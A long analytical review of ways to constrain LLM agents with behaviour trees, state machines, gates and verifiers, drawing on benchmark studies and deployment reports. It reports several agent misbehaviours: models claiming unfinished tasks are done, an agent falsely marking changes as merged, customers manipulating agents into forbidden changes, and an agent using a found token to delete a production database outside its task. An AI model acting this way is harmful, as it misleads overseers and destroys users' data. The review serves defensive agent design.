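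*s*(*c*) = (1/*m*) × [log P(*t*₁) + log P(*t*₂) + … + log P(*tₘ*)],

where each probability depends on the description of the situation, the question and the tokens before it. Taking the average reduces the advantage of short options. The model processes the description once and reuses the result for every option. This made decisions 2.4 to 4.2 times faster than having the model write out its choice under the same restrictions.

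After each action, separate code tests a postcondition, such as whether the object is now in the gripper. The model also outputs an assessment of whether the stage is complete, but the tree advances only if the postcondition is met.

In the main test, a simulated robot sorted four objects into bins. For each object, the tree had separate nodes for picking it up, carrying it and putting it down. The comparison agent had the same tree and postconditions, but its menu always listed all five skills, four objects and four destinations. Both agents used Qwen2.5-3B, which is small by current standards.

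In 120 saved situations, the agent with the short menu chose the correct skill and object 113 times (94%), compared with 90 times (75%) for the agent with the full menu. In complete runs, the short-menu agent sorted all four objects in 18 of 30 episodes (60%), and the full-menu agent never did.

The full-menu agent scored zero even though the tree checked its choices. It picked up an object correctly, but at the next node it chose to pick something up again instead of carrying the object to its bin. The tree refused all 90 such choices without suggesting an alternative, so the agent got no further. The 60-point difference therefore measures how much it helps to remove invalid options rather than only refuse them, at least with a small model that repeats its mistakes. Wake and Wagle point out that hiding the invalid options in the full menu would have had the same effect. For a refund agent,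 this means leaving the payment tool out of the model's list until the draft has passed, as well as refusing early payments.

A short menu wasn't enough by itself. A third agent had the same short menus but wrote its choice one token at a time, always taking the most probable token that could still lead to a listed option. It was right in 68 of the 120 situations and completed no episodes, because it never chose the angled grasp that some objects needed.

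The results also depended on the order of the options. Over seven orders, the agent with the short menu made between 90 and 113 correct choices, and the agent with the full menu made between 14 and 90. The short menu was better in every order, but the main results used the most favourable of the seven for both agents, and the complete runs used only that order. The 120 situations also repeat a few basic types, so they provide less evidence than 120 distinct situations would. A slightly larger model, Qwen3-4B, made 120 correct choices and completed 8 of 10 episodes with the short menu, compared with 90 correct choices and no completed episodes with the full menu.

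Menus also need an option for cases where none of the others is right. Wake and Wagle added "abstain" to the list and tested it on 60 cases. The model abstained in 28 of the 30 cases with no valid option, but chose correctly in only 17 of the 30 that had one. Its scores rank the options but don't reliably show whether any of them is good enough.

### Replaying the same scores under different rules

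In SharedKV-BT, stage gating limits the agent to actions that belong to the current stage, while the postcondition determines whether that stage is finished. Switching either off in a live run wouldn't cleanly isolate its effect, because the robot would act differently and the model would then face new situations and give new answers.

Wake and Wagle avoided this by saving the model's scores and replaying them. They used five runs of a task in which the robot stacks one block on another, and saved the scores in each run before the grasp, before the placement and at the end. They then applied four sets of rules to the same 15 sets of scores.

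| Rules | Actions out of order | Task ended too early |
|---|---|---|
| Stage gating and postcondition | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Postcondition only | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Stage gating only | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Neither | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

All ten errors occurred in the ten situations where the task was unfinished, and in each the model's scores favoured declaring it done. Without stage gating, the agent chose the "done" action before it had grasped or placed the block. Without the postcondition, the task ended when the model reported completion. Each control prevented only one of these two failures, so an agent with a model like this needs both.

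The model's scores never changed, so the rules account for all of the differences. The fixed scores also limit the replay, because once a model declares every unfinished task done, the table follows almost directly from the rules. The replay's 15 situations, all from one task, can't show how often models do this. The complete runs give some indication, since over 120 episodes of four manipulation tasks, the model issued eight finish requests and the postcondition blocked seven.

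The robot completed 102 of the 120 episodes, and Wake and Wagle attribute the other 18 to failures in carrying out permitted actions, such as opening a door. In a kitchen navigation task, the agent took no action out of order but completed only one of ten runs, because the route planner failed at the first goal in the other nine.

Some of these postconditions depend on the simulator's internal state, which a real robot can't read. In *From Dialogue to Execution*, Suzuki, Hori and colleagues (2026) used a behaviour tree to control a real two-armed robot making a smoothie. A model compared images taken before and after each action to judge whether, for example, the strawberry was in the blender. The tree tried a failed step up to three times and then called a member of staff. If the model wrongly judged that the strawberry was in the blender, the robot would go on to the next step with the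 fruit still on the table. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that the least reliable action, rather than the planner, limits what such a robot can do.

### Trees distilled from logs

People wrote the structure of the triage and sorting systems by hand. In *Traversal-as-Policy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead extract the structure from records of earlier agent runs and call the result a Gated Behavior Tree. Code cuts each successful run into segments wherever something visible changes, such as a file edit or the start of a test, and a model writes a short description of each segment. Code then merges similar segments, so that many runs form one tree of steps that have worked before.

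The system builds its gates from runs that broke a safety rule. It replays each run and shortens it to the smallest sequence that still breaks the rule. A model then proposes code to block that sequence. The system accepts the code only if it blocks all known bad cases and no more than 1% or 2% of a sample of safe ones. Later versions may add gates but may not let through anything an earlier gate has blocked.

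On a new task, the model proposes a next step, and the program looks for a similar step among the children of the current node. If it finds one, the model carries out only that step. Despite its name, the structure works more like a map of past solutions than an ordinary behaviour tree, because the model's proposal helps select the next node. If the agent gets stuck, the program searches the map for a short, low-risk path to a successful ending.

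The gates check every high-risk action, such as deleting a file, starting a program or sending data over the network, before it runs. Li and colleagues describe the gates as deterministic. Most are plain code, but some pass the content of an action to a small safety model, Llama Guard 3. The model's settings are fixed so that it always gives the same answer to the same input, though that answer can be wrong.

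The main test ran GPT-4o on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the table, "guardrail" means the gates that apply everywhere, used without the tree. The repaired tree includes changes that Li and colleagues made after studying failed runs.

| System | Tasks solved | Runs with a violation | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 34.6% | 14 (2.8%) | 208,000 |
| Guardrail only | 38.8% | 4 (0.8%) | 196,000 |
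| Guardrail and basic tree | 50.2% | 2 (0.4%) | 148,000 |
| Guardrail and repaired tree | 73.6% | 1 (0.2%) | 126,000 |

The guardrail accounts for ten of the 13 violations that disappeared, and the tree accounts for 35 of the 39 points by which success rose. Violations also fell from four to one in 500 runs after adding the tree, but that difference is too small to credit to it. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, the guardrail alone reduced violations from 3.4% to 0.9% and left success at about 19%, while the full system solved 67%.

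The low violation rates are partly due to how Li and colleagues measured them. They built the gates using bad cases from the same monitors that count violations in the test. If the monitors don't recognise an action as harmful, it counts as safe, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the near-zero rates.

### What the tree contributed

The 35-point gain attributed to the tree has several sources. Without the search that rescues a stuck agent, the system solved 70.2% of the tasks. The agent also kept a short list of completed steps in place of its full history. When it used the history instead, cut to fit a 32,000-token window, it solved 60.6%, so some of the gain comes from better memory.

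Another part of the improvement comes from a stronger model. In the repair stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified where failed runs on other benchmarks had gone wrong and helped to add a better next step from a similar successful run. This stage accounts for the rise from 50.2% to 73.6%. Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with the same lessons written into its prompt as advice, as Wu and colleagues did with their refined ReAct prompt. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement depends on the tree controlling the agent.

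The tree doesn't apply to every task. Li and colleagues count a run as covered if the program confidently assigns the task to one of 21 families, stays within that family and finds a sufficiently similar step every time. On SWE-bench Verified, 86% of runs were covered. The agent solved 80.2% of these and 32.9% of the rest, where the base agent solved the same share. Task difficulty explains little of the difference between covered and uncovered runs, because the agent solved only 39.8% of the covered tasks with the guardrail alone.

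Overlap between the tasks used to build the tree and those used to test it would be a more serious problem. In the main experiment, the tree for SWE-bench Verified came from six other programming benchmarks, with no steps from runs on the test tasks. In a separate check, Li and colleagues divided SWE-bench by software project so that the tree never included runs on the project under test, and the system still solved 68.8%. These controls make it unlikely that the tree stored the answers, although the researchers looked at the benchmarks when they defined the 21 families.

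The results on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, are harder to believe. Without web browsing, the full system raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.7% to 87.3%, and to 97.9% on the covered questions. The tree came from unrelated benchmarks, including logic problems and general assistant tasks. A good procedure can prevent calculation errors, but it can't supply chemistry that the model doesn't know. In another experiment, Li and colleagues built the tree from other GPQA questions, which ought to be more relevant, but GPT-4o scored only 63.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the tree built from the same benchmark scored 63.1%, against 73.6% for the tree from other benchmarks. Until someone repeats the work, the ranking of the four systems in the table seems more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

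The score of 73.6% is also less impressive now than the rise from 34.6% suggests. GPT-4o, which reached it with the tree, dates from 2024. On the same 500 tasks, Qiu and Gill's plain agent solved 71.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and the leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger. Nobody has shown that the tree would add much to a current model, which already avoids many of the errors the tree corrects.

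Small models may gain more. When Li and colleagues built the tree from other SWE-bench tasks, it raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B from 14.0% to 58.8% and halved the tokens used per task. Arbor's smallest model improved similarly, from 15% to 67%. A company that must run its agent on cheap or local hardware could reasonably build such a structure for the accuracy alone. With a frontier model, it would have to justify the work mainly by lower running costs and the actions that the gates block.

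## What fixed structure costs in flexibility

Li and colleagues' tree of past solutions gave the agent no advantage on tasks the tree didn't cover. A hand-written graph likewise works only for cases its developer thought of. This limit causes problems in three situations, all of which the refund agent can run into.

In the simplest case, the customer asks for something the developer didn't plan for. Halfway through a complaint about a broken lamp, the customer asks whether a different bulb would fit. None of the five states answers questions about bulbs, so the agent has to ignore the question or hand the case to an employee. The developer can add a state for side questions, but a plain state machine doesn't record which state it came from, so it needs a separate copy of that state for every state a customer might interrupt. A behaviour tree needs only one branch near the root, because every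 tick starts at the root.

Sometimes there is also a good reason to change the order of the steps. An employee who reads that an order is two years old would check the policy first, without drafting a refund, whereas the state machine always drafts the refund first.

A fixed structure does the most harm when it is wrong. Suppose a courier's system starts recording lost parcels as delivered. The graph's delivery check then rejects every claim for a lost parcel. After the thirtieth such complaint in a morning, an employee would suspect the courier's data, but the graph has no state for handling unreliable records and goes on rejecting claims one at a time.

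Some refusals are intended, though. A customer who demands payment before the check is also asking for a different order of steps, but the shop built the graph to prevent that. A fair test of flexibility has to distinguish such requests from harmless detours.

### FlowAgent: advice first, then a block

In *FLOWAGENT*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to let the agent depart from the procedure without skipping required steps. Their workflow language lists the agent's tools and possible replies, along with any steps that must come before each one. It then describes the whole procedure in a mixture of pseudocode and ordinary English. In their hospital example, the agent must confirm that a hospital exists before looking up a department there, and it must register an appointment before telling the patient the result. It can answer an unrelated question at any time, because doing so has no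 prerequisites. A refund workflow would require "check" before "pay", and "pay" before "tell the customer the money is on its way".

Two sets of controllers apply these prerequisites. Before the model chooses a step, advisory controllers show it which steps it can't reach yet. Blocking controllers then reject the chosen step if its prerequisites haven't been met, and the model tries again.

Shi and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who interrupted the procedure by changing their minds, skipping ahead, going back or giving irrelevant answers. The comparison agents had the same workflow in their prompts, written in one of three formats. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-4o met the customer's main goals.

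| Test set | FlowAgent | FlowAgent, with interruptions | Best prompted agent | Best prompted agent, with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 68% | 32% | 63% | 18% |
| STAR | 43% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| SGD | 33% | 7% | 35% | 4% |

Under interruption, FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half on every set. The paper describes the decline as slight, which is fair for the share of sub-tasks completed on the in-house set (down from 85% to 75%) but not for success. FlowAgent held up better than the prompted agents, but none of the comparison agents ran on a fixed graph, so the experiment can't show how much such a graph would have reduced flexibility.

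Shi and colleagues also removed the controllers in turn, again with interruptions. On the in-house set, success was 57% with both kinds, 56% without the blocking controllers and 44% without either. On STAR, the figures were 22%, 21% and 13%. On SGD, success fell from 17% to 8% without the blocking controllers and hardly changed when the advisory ones were removed too. These figures don't match the main results, where FlowAgent scored 32% on the interrupted in-house conversations, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that telling the model about missing steps often improves success more than blocking its mistakes, but the size of the differences deserves little weight.

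### How well models follow a procedure they are given

The earliest benchmark of this ability, *FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, mid-2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It gave models written procedures for 51 customer-service and office scenarios. GPT-4o completed 35% of the sessions without the procedure and at most 43% with it. When the model also had to work out which of several procedures applied, the rates were 34% without them and at most 41% with them. In both settings, the results differed little whether the procedure was written as prose, code or a flowchart.

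JourneyBench, by Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, compares a prompted procedure with an enforced one. It appeared in January 2026 but tests models from 2024. One agent has the whole procedure and all the tools in a single prompt. The other receives the instructions and tools for one node at a time, and code chooses the next node from the result of each tool call. A conversation scores zero if the agent makes a missing, extra or misordered tool call. Otherwise it scores the share of the tool inputs that were right. GPT-4o's average scores were:

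| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

When something went wrong in JourneyBench's tests, the node-by-node agent did much better than the prompted agent, so rigid structure did not make it brittle there. The right response was to stop, and the prompted agent often carried on without the missing result. However, an agent that found a sensible way around a broken tool would have scored zero, because it would have made a call that was not on the list. JourneyBench therefore measures whether an agent follows the procedure after a failure, which is only part of what a business means by flexibility.

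### A verifier that keeps the agent's place

An agent can also keep control of the conversation while a separate component tracks the procedure. In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), that component is a second language model, the verifier. A pipeline first turns the company's written policy into a graph. Each time the customer writes, the verifier starts from each open request's recorded position and follows the graph to the first step that the conversation and tool results don't yet support. It then sends the agent the requirements for that step. If the customer with the broken lamp asks about bulbs, the agent can answer while the refund's position stays recorded.

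Kang and colleagues tested the system on the three domains of τ²-Bench, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. They compared the system with a plain agent and with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, in which a model checks each change to a customer's account just before it happens.

| System | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
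|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46% | 60% | 19% |
| Check before each change (PolicyGuard) | 58% | 61% | 20% |
| Guide through the procedure (PolicyGuide) | 62% | 61% | 61% |

The average rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, a smaller part from airline and very little from retail. Over half of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 4% or 5% in the other two domains. A telecom agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone, and confirm that it worked. On a separate measure that Kang and colleagues wrote themselves, 56% of telecom attempts both succeeded and followed the required order, compared with 18% for the plain agent.

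The verifier and the graph were both necessary. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, the full system solved 68%. A verifier with the policy text but no graph solved 35%. FlowAgent, using the same graph translated into its own language, also solved 35%. An agent with the graph in its prompt but no verifier solved 33%. In retail, adding the graph to the agent's prompt lowered its score from 58% to 35%.

PolicyGuide also helped against manipulative customers, who invented reasons why they qualified for forbidden changes. In 80 attempts (20 tasks, four attempts at each), they succeeded 7 times (8.7%) against PolicyGuide, 10 times (12.5%) against PolicyGuard and 16 times (20.0%) against the plain agent. The difference between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard could be chance. False claims probably had less effect because PolicyGuide's verifier accepts a fact about eligibility only when a tool result confirms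 it.

The system blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but the change goes through if the agent immediately repeats the call. If the verifier crashes, the agent continues without it. The system costs about $0.40 per conversation. In an audit of 18 failed attempts, the most common failure was sending the customer to a person too early.

### Graphs that grow during a run

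PolicyGuide's graph stays fixed once someone has approved it, so it wouldn't detect that the courier's data had gone wrong. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose graph can gain states while the agent works. Their task, taken from research on children, uses a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The agent must work out which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them or any one. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after the agent has lit the machine a set number of times.

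All three agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had no graph. Another had a fixed graph of four states, for testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating the evidence and verifying the answer. In the third, a smaller model also read the latest steps and rated from 0 to 10 how clearly a rule that used to work had stopped working. At 6 or above, the program added a state for investigating the change and told the agent about it. Each agent had 50 runs with a difficult second rule:

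| Agent | Correct answers | Gave an answer before lighting the machine under the new rule | Correct among runs that did light it under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 70% | 14% | 73% |
| Fixed graph | 68% | 28% | 94% |
| Expandable graph | 90% | 6% | 95% |

The fixed graph made the agent search more systematically, so it reasoned better about the new rule when it got that far. The graph also made the agent trigger the rule change more often, but none of its states dealt with a changed rule. The agent submitted an outdated answer in 28% of runs, and the fixed graph produced the lowest score despite the better reasoning.

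The expandable graph allows only four additions, all of which its designers wrote in advance, including one for a changed rule. When they made the machine respond at random or depend on the order of the objects, the additions brought no reliable gain. The announcement of a new state may also explain part of the effect, because no agent received the announcement without the state. The monitoring added 30% to 50% to the cost of a run.

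A shop could use the same idea to detect a cluster of rejected claims and add a state for requesting proof of delivery from the courier. This makes the guarantee harder to maintain, because the developer's search for unchecked routes to payment covered only the original graph. The program should repeat the search after every addition, or refuse any new transition into Pay.

### Whether better models make the structure unnecessary

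*Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) recommended writing plans by hand for repetitive tasks because language models planned poorly. That reason has weakened, but Qi and colleagues argue that control decisions sampled from a model carry no guarantee, however strong the model is.

Their design also addresses the criticism that fixed structure is rigid. A function can prompt the model to choose the next stage and branch on the reply, and that stage can call further functions, so the graph takes shape during the run. An open-ended search becomes a loop in which the model chooses each step, while code sets the maximum number of steps and determines when to stop.

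A computer-use agent built this way was tested on three domains of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 94% of the browser tasks, 80% of the tasks spanning several applications and 100% of the operating-system tasks. The same model's entries on the public leaderboard scored 79%, 60% and 92%. Those entries used up to 100 steps, while the new agent was limited to 15. The agents differ in more than their control flow, so the whole gain can't be attributed to control flow.

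The strongest measured case against orchestration comes from Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same procedures either as a whole flowchart in the prompt, which the model followed on its own, or one node at a time through LangGraph. A language model graded 200 simulated conversations per domain for each setup. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for following the procedure to its end.

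| Domain | Failures, flowchart in the prompt | Failures, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support (14 nodes) | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 5% | 17% |

A second grader from another company also rated the prompted agent higher on task success, accuracy and consistency in every domain. The prompted agent cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because every call included the full flowchart. The LangGraph agent tended to repeat questions, skip phases or loop. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to showing the model one node at a time, but one of their examples is weak. They say the LangGraph agent lost track of whether a travel budget was per person, but in the excerpt the simulated customer first calls the budget a total for four people and later denies it.

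This result contradicts the practice of many developers more than it contradicts Qi and colleagues. At each branch, the LangGraph agent still relied on a model to choose the next node, in an extra call with less information than the prompted agent had. In JourneyBench, where code chose the node from tool results, the structured agent matched or beat the prompted one. The conversations in Dennis and colleagues' test also involved no tools or outside records, so a gate had no actions, such as payments, to block. Dennis and colleagues say that orchestration may still help with tools, smaller models or procedures too long for a prompt. Their longest flowchart took about 4,000 tokens, whereas Arbor's triage tree took about 120,000, and there, tracking the position in code helped even the strongest models.

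Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit of fixed structure shrinks as models improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) has strong models build harnesses for weaker ones. It reports that the gains shrink as the target model gets stronger, and that a harness can then disrupt behaviour that was already correct. PM-Bench showed a similar loss when a gate relied on poor judgement.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness, but found otherwise. The study ran five models on general research tasks with a plain loop and two structured designs, one that planned before acting and one that also reviewed progress. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst design was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, after excluding runs affected by a software defect, and 6 points for GPT-5.5. The plain loop had different web tools, so structure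 alone may not explain the gap. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful.

Coding agents now mostly use a simple loop. All four harnesses in *DCAS* (2026) run one, though asking for a written plan first still raised scores. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes that a few basic tools bring most of the gain in completed tasks and that further work on the harness mainly improves safety and operations. This is an intuition the paper did not measure, but it fits the results from the airline gates, where the stronger model gained little in task success.

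*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers another possible reason why some outside help persists. It argues that a model able to perform each step of a harness may still be unable to represent the whole computation, so doing without the harness could require a larger model or more reasoning steps. The experiments used small models trained on nested brackets and a puzzle game, which are very different from customer service.

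### Fixing only the steps before an irreversible action

As a middle option between a full graph and a free loop, developers can leave the model in charge of the conversation and fix only the path to irreversible actions. The refund agent could look up orders, ask questions and redraft in any sequence. The payment tool would run the check itself and refuse any request that failed, and the refused case would go to an employee. A question about bulbs would need no new state, and an agent that noticed a two-year-old order could skip the draft. The courier's false records would still block valid claims, but an employee would see the blocked claims pile up.

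In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a general agent built on OpenAI's Codex scored lower on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games than an agent designed for them. The general agent's instructions already included the rule for restarting a game, but having a script make that one decision recovered roughly 34% to 60% of the difference. Rodionov cautions that some of the gains in the study may come from extra computation rather than better control.

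PolicyGuide's results indicate where this compromise is enough. In the airline domain, checking only the changes to bookings achieved most of what the full guide did, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent the two tied at 78%. In telecom, the same approach achieved almost nothing, because the agent's mistakes came earlier, in the diagnosis and the instructions to the customer.

Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can keep an agent within a procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first departure from that procedure. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer with a valid claim that the policy excludes the claim, and the customer gives up. The agent never attempts a payment, so the payment gate never runs. A shop that wants to prevent wrongful refusals must also put a check before that message, as FlowAgent does by giving replies their own prerequisites.

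## Faults in deployed workflows and actions that escape the check

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks. Companies that build agents for customers or staff have also explained why they moved some decisions from the model into code. These are self-reports without control groups, so they are better evidence of which faults occur than of how much the new structure helped.

### What builders report

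In the earlier version of Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building customer-service agents, the model made every decision. Salesforce explains that identical requests could take different routes, so a workflow that passed its tests might behave differently with customers. The agent kept no record of completed steps and sometimes returned to one the user had already finished. Even a simple exchange needed at least three model calls. In another article, Salesforce says that agents follow prompt instructions 95% of the time, and that a 5% failure rate is unacceptable for tasks such as order returns.

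An agent could also lose track of its task when a user digressed. In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui, who leads the platform's software engineering, gives the example of someone asking about the weather in Austin while an agent helps them fill in a home builder's inquiry form. Salesforce responded by storing the agent's position outside the conversation, as PolicyGuide does.

The redesigned platform, generally available since February 2026, mixes scripted and model-driven steps. The developer writes a script, the platform compiles it into a graph, and a state machine runs the graph. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the account details, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. The transfer tool is left off the model's list of available tools until the variable `validation_passed`, which starts as false, becomes true. Mui reports better case resolution and customer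 satisfaction on Salesforce's own help site than with a help centre that people had to browse, but the comparison doesn't include an agent without the graph.

Will Larson moved a much smaller task into code. At the company Imprint, engineers post code changes in a chat channel for review, and Larson wanted an agent to mark the ones that had already been merged. The model could look up each change on GitHub, but Larson reports in *Building an internal agent* that it sometimes marked unmerged changes as merged, and colleagues then ignored those changes. A Python script now controls such workflows and can call a model where that helps. New workflows at Imprint still start as model-driven, and engineers convert only those that prove unreliable or slow. Larson adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can almost always turn the prompt into a script on the first attempt, so adding the structure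 later takes little effort.

*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a system, developed with Mastercard, in which code handles card details instead of a model. When someone registers a card, the graph pauses to ask for the details, and code validates them, for instance with the checksum built into card numbers. The program stores the details in state variables, and later steps read them from there, so no model has to repeat a card number. Faulty code can still overwrite a variable, so Chua and colleagues go too far when they claim that this design means critical information can never be tampered with.

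The system has run only in simulation, with stand-ins for the real payment services. It kept the data safe, but models still choose which workflow to start, and not all of them did so reliably. GPT-4.1 completed all 250 payment requests, while Qwen3 32B completed only 39.6%, although it had registered cards correctly 99.6% of the time.

### Bugs in the wiring

Builders tend to write about the faults that a redesign removed, but public bug reports show what still goes wrong after a developer has drawn the graph. Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 861 reports from 13 open-source orchestration frameworks and classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning defects in how the steps fit together rather than in the model or the installation. They counted only bugs that can be recognised from the workflow before it runs, so the study can't show what share of all agent failures comes from workflow bugs.

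About a quarter of the bugs are visible in the graph's shape, such as a route to a step that doesn't exist. The other three quarters depend on how the steps behave, so a developer who reviews only the diagram would miss most of them. Chen and colleagues sort the bugs into six categories:

| Category | A reported fault | A similar fault in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | The graph keeps calling the same step after its supervisor has returned FINISH | Failed drafts go back to Draft, with no limit on attempts |
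| Broken data handoffs | A screening step sends its verdict in a form that no later step accepts | The fraud check's result never reaches the payment step |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router returns "researcher_tool_node", but the developer registered "researcher_tools" | The router returns "employee", but the state is called Person |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel steps write to one field, and one result overwrites the other | The policy check's "pass" replaces the fraud check's "fail" |
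| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow asks its parent for input and never receives the answer | The approval workflow never receives the employee's decision |
| Role and interrupt violations | A component meant only to assign turns has tools of its own | The step that assigns cases can also issue refunds |

The last category also covers confirmations that come in the wrong order, or before the agent has produced anything to confirm. These are easy to program by mistake. According to LangChain's documentation, a LangGraph node that pauses for human input restarts from its first line when it resumes, and the framework matches saved answers to the node's questions strictly by order.

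Suppose a refund node pauses for an employee to answer two questions. The first, used only for orders under $50, is whether the customer may keep the item. The second, used for every order, is whether to pay. The employee answers yes to the first question, but during the pause someone corrects the order's value to $80. When the node restarts, it skips the first question and uses the saved "yes" as approval to pay. LangChain warns developers not to skip questions conditionally within a node. It also advises them to reread prices, stock and policy after a long pause, and to treat a changed request as a new job that needs its own approval.

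The person may also approve something other than what they were shown. In *Interrupts on LangGraph Platform*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user reports that the second approval pause displayed the previous plan instead of the revised one. In one open-source project, Chen and colleagues found that two runs could store their identifiers in the same slot, so an approval resumed the wrong run. To guard against both faults, the employee's answer should include the case number, the question and the fingerprint of the draft on the screen, and the payment code should compare all three with the refund it is about to send.

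Testing can miss overwritten state. An example workflow in NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit splits a batch of documents among parallel steps, which all write their summaries to one list. The developers had not specified how to merge simultaneous writes, so either one summary replaced another or the run crashed. This happened only with batches large enough to need several steps at once. In the refund agent, the policy check and the fraud check should each have their own field, and the payment code should require a pass in both. The false "done" marks in the procurement test showed that a wrong record does more harm than a missing one.

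Chen and colleagues found loops that lacked a working limit. In one project, the program could never reach the limit on the number of steps. In another, the counter for failed attempts restarted each time the workflow set up its sub-agent again, so the limit never applied. A third loop had no limit of its own and ended only when the model set a flag.

They also found a workflow that sent its drafts to a reviewer but returned the final revision unreviewed, a gap that a loop can hide.

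### What an analyser can find before a run

Chen and colleagues built a program, APSIS, to find such bugs. It converts a workflow from any of six frameworks into a common graph and adds notes about behaviour, such as which inputs a step requires and how a field merges simultaneous writes. It then compares the graph with twelve patterns. For example, it reports a runaway loop if a group of steps can all reach one another and the group has no suitable exit.

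In a test on 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions, APSIS found 113 of the bugs (84%) and gave 11 false alarms on the repaired ones, so 91% of its warnings were correct. Without the notes about behaviour, it found only half of the bugs. The frameworks' built-in checks found none. Three language models asked to judge the same workflows found 77% to 88% of the bugs but also reported a bug in 49% to 67% of the repaired versions.

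The 91% would be lower in ordinary use, because half of the test workflows were faulty by design. If one workflow in ten were faulty, the same error rates would produce about 84 correct warnings and 73 false ones per 1,000 workflows. That may still be acceptable for a tool that takes less than a second. When applied to more than 40 active open-source projects, APSIS found 36 previously unreported bugs. The maintainers have fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

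APSIS examines only how a workflow's steps are connected before a run. If a router can choose among several steps, APSIS treats every choice as possible and can't predict whether the router will choose well. It also can't determine whether a check applies the right policy, or whether the agent can read a payment key stored in a file. Its patterns describe faults common to many workflows, so a shop that wants to rule out payment without a passed check has to add a rule for that or do its own search for routes that allow it.

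Chen and colleagues motivate their work with three incidents, but the original reports don't fully support using them as examples. In one, they say, an early coding agent called Devin looped for over a day and drained its budgets because it had no halting condition. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), written by the three people who gave Devin the task, reports that they asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that would have allowed it. They don't mention a missing halting condition or a drained budget.

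The evidence is weaker for another incident, a loop between agents said to have cost $47,000. Chen and colleagues cite Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, which retells someone else's post and lists weekly costs that add up to only about $25,700. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to GetOnStack, a company developing a product for running such agents. Anhaia's remedy, code that stops a conversation after a fixed number of steps or amount of spending, is still sound and easy to implement.

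### Another path to the same effect

The third incident is better documented, and analysing the workflow graph would not have prevented it. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database.

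The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume would help. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's API. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately. The token also gave access to the whole account, far more than the work required. Chen and colleagues write that the agent also wiped every backup. According to Abdelwahab, the backups only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data.

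This breaks the guarantee's first condition, that no other path leads to the action. The refund agent has the same weakness if its Draft state includes a general-purpose tool, such as a command line for reading order files, on a machine that also stores the payment key, even though the diagram shows only one route to Pay. A gate on the payment tool also doesn't cover store credit, discount codes or free replacements, through which the shop can lose the same money. The developer should therefore list every outcome that costs the shop money, then find every tool and credential that can cause it.

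Each state should offer only the tools its work requires. In Draft, this means a function that can read the current customer's orders but not change them. The payment key should permit only refunds and belongs in a separate service that runs the gate, where the agent's process can't read it. Abdelwahab similarly recommends short-lived tokens, access limited to the current project, and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent with a fixed set of tools cannot go rogue is true only if the agent can't reach a broader token, as it could at PocketOS.

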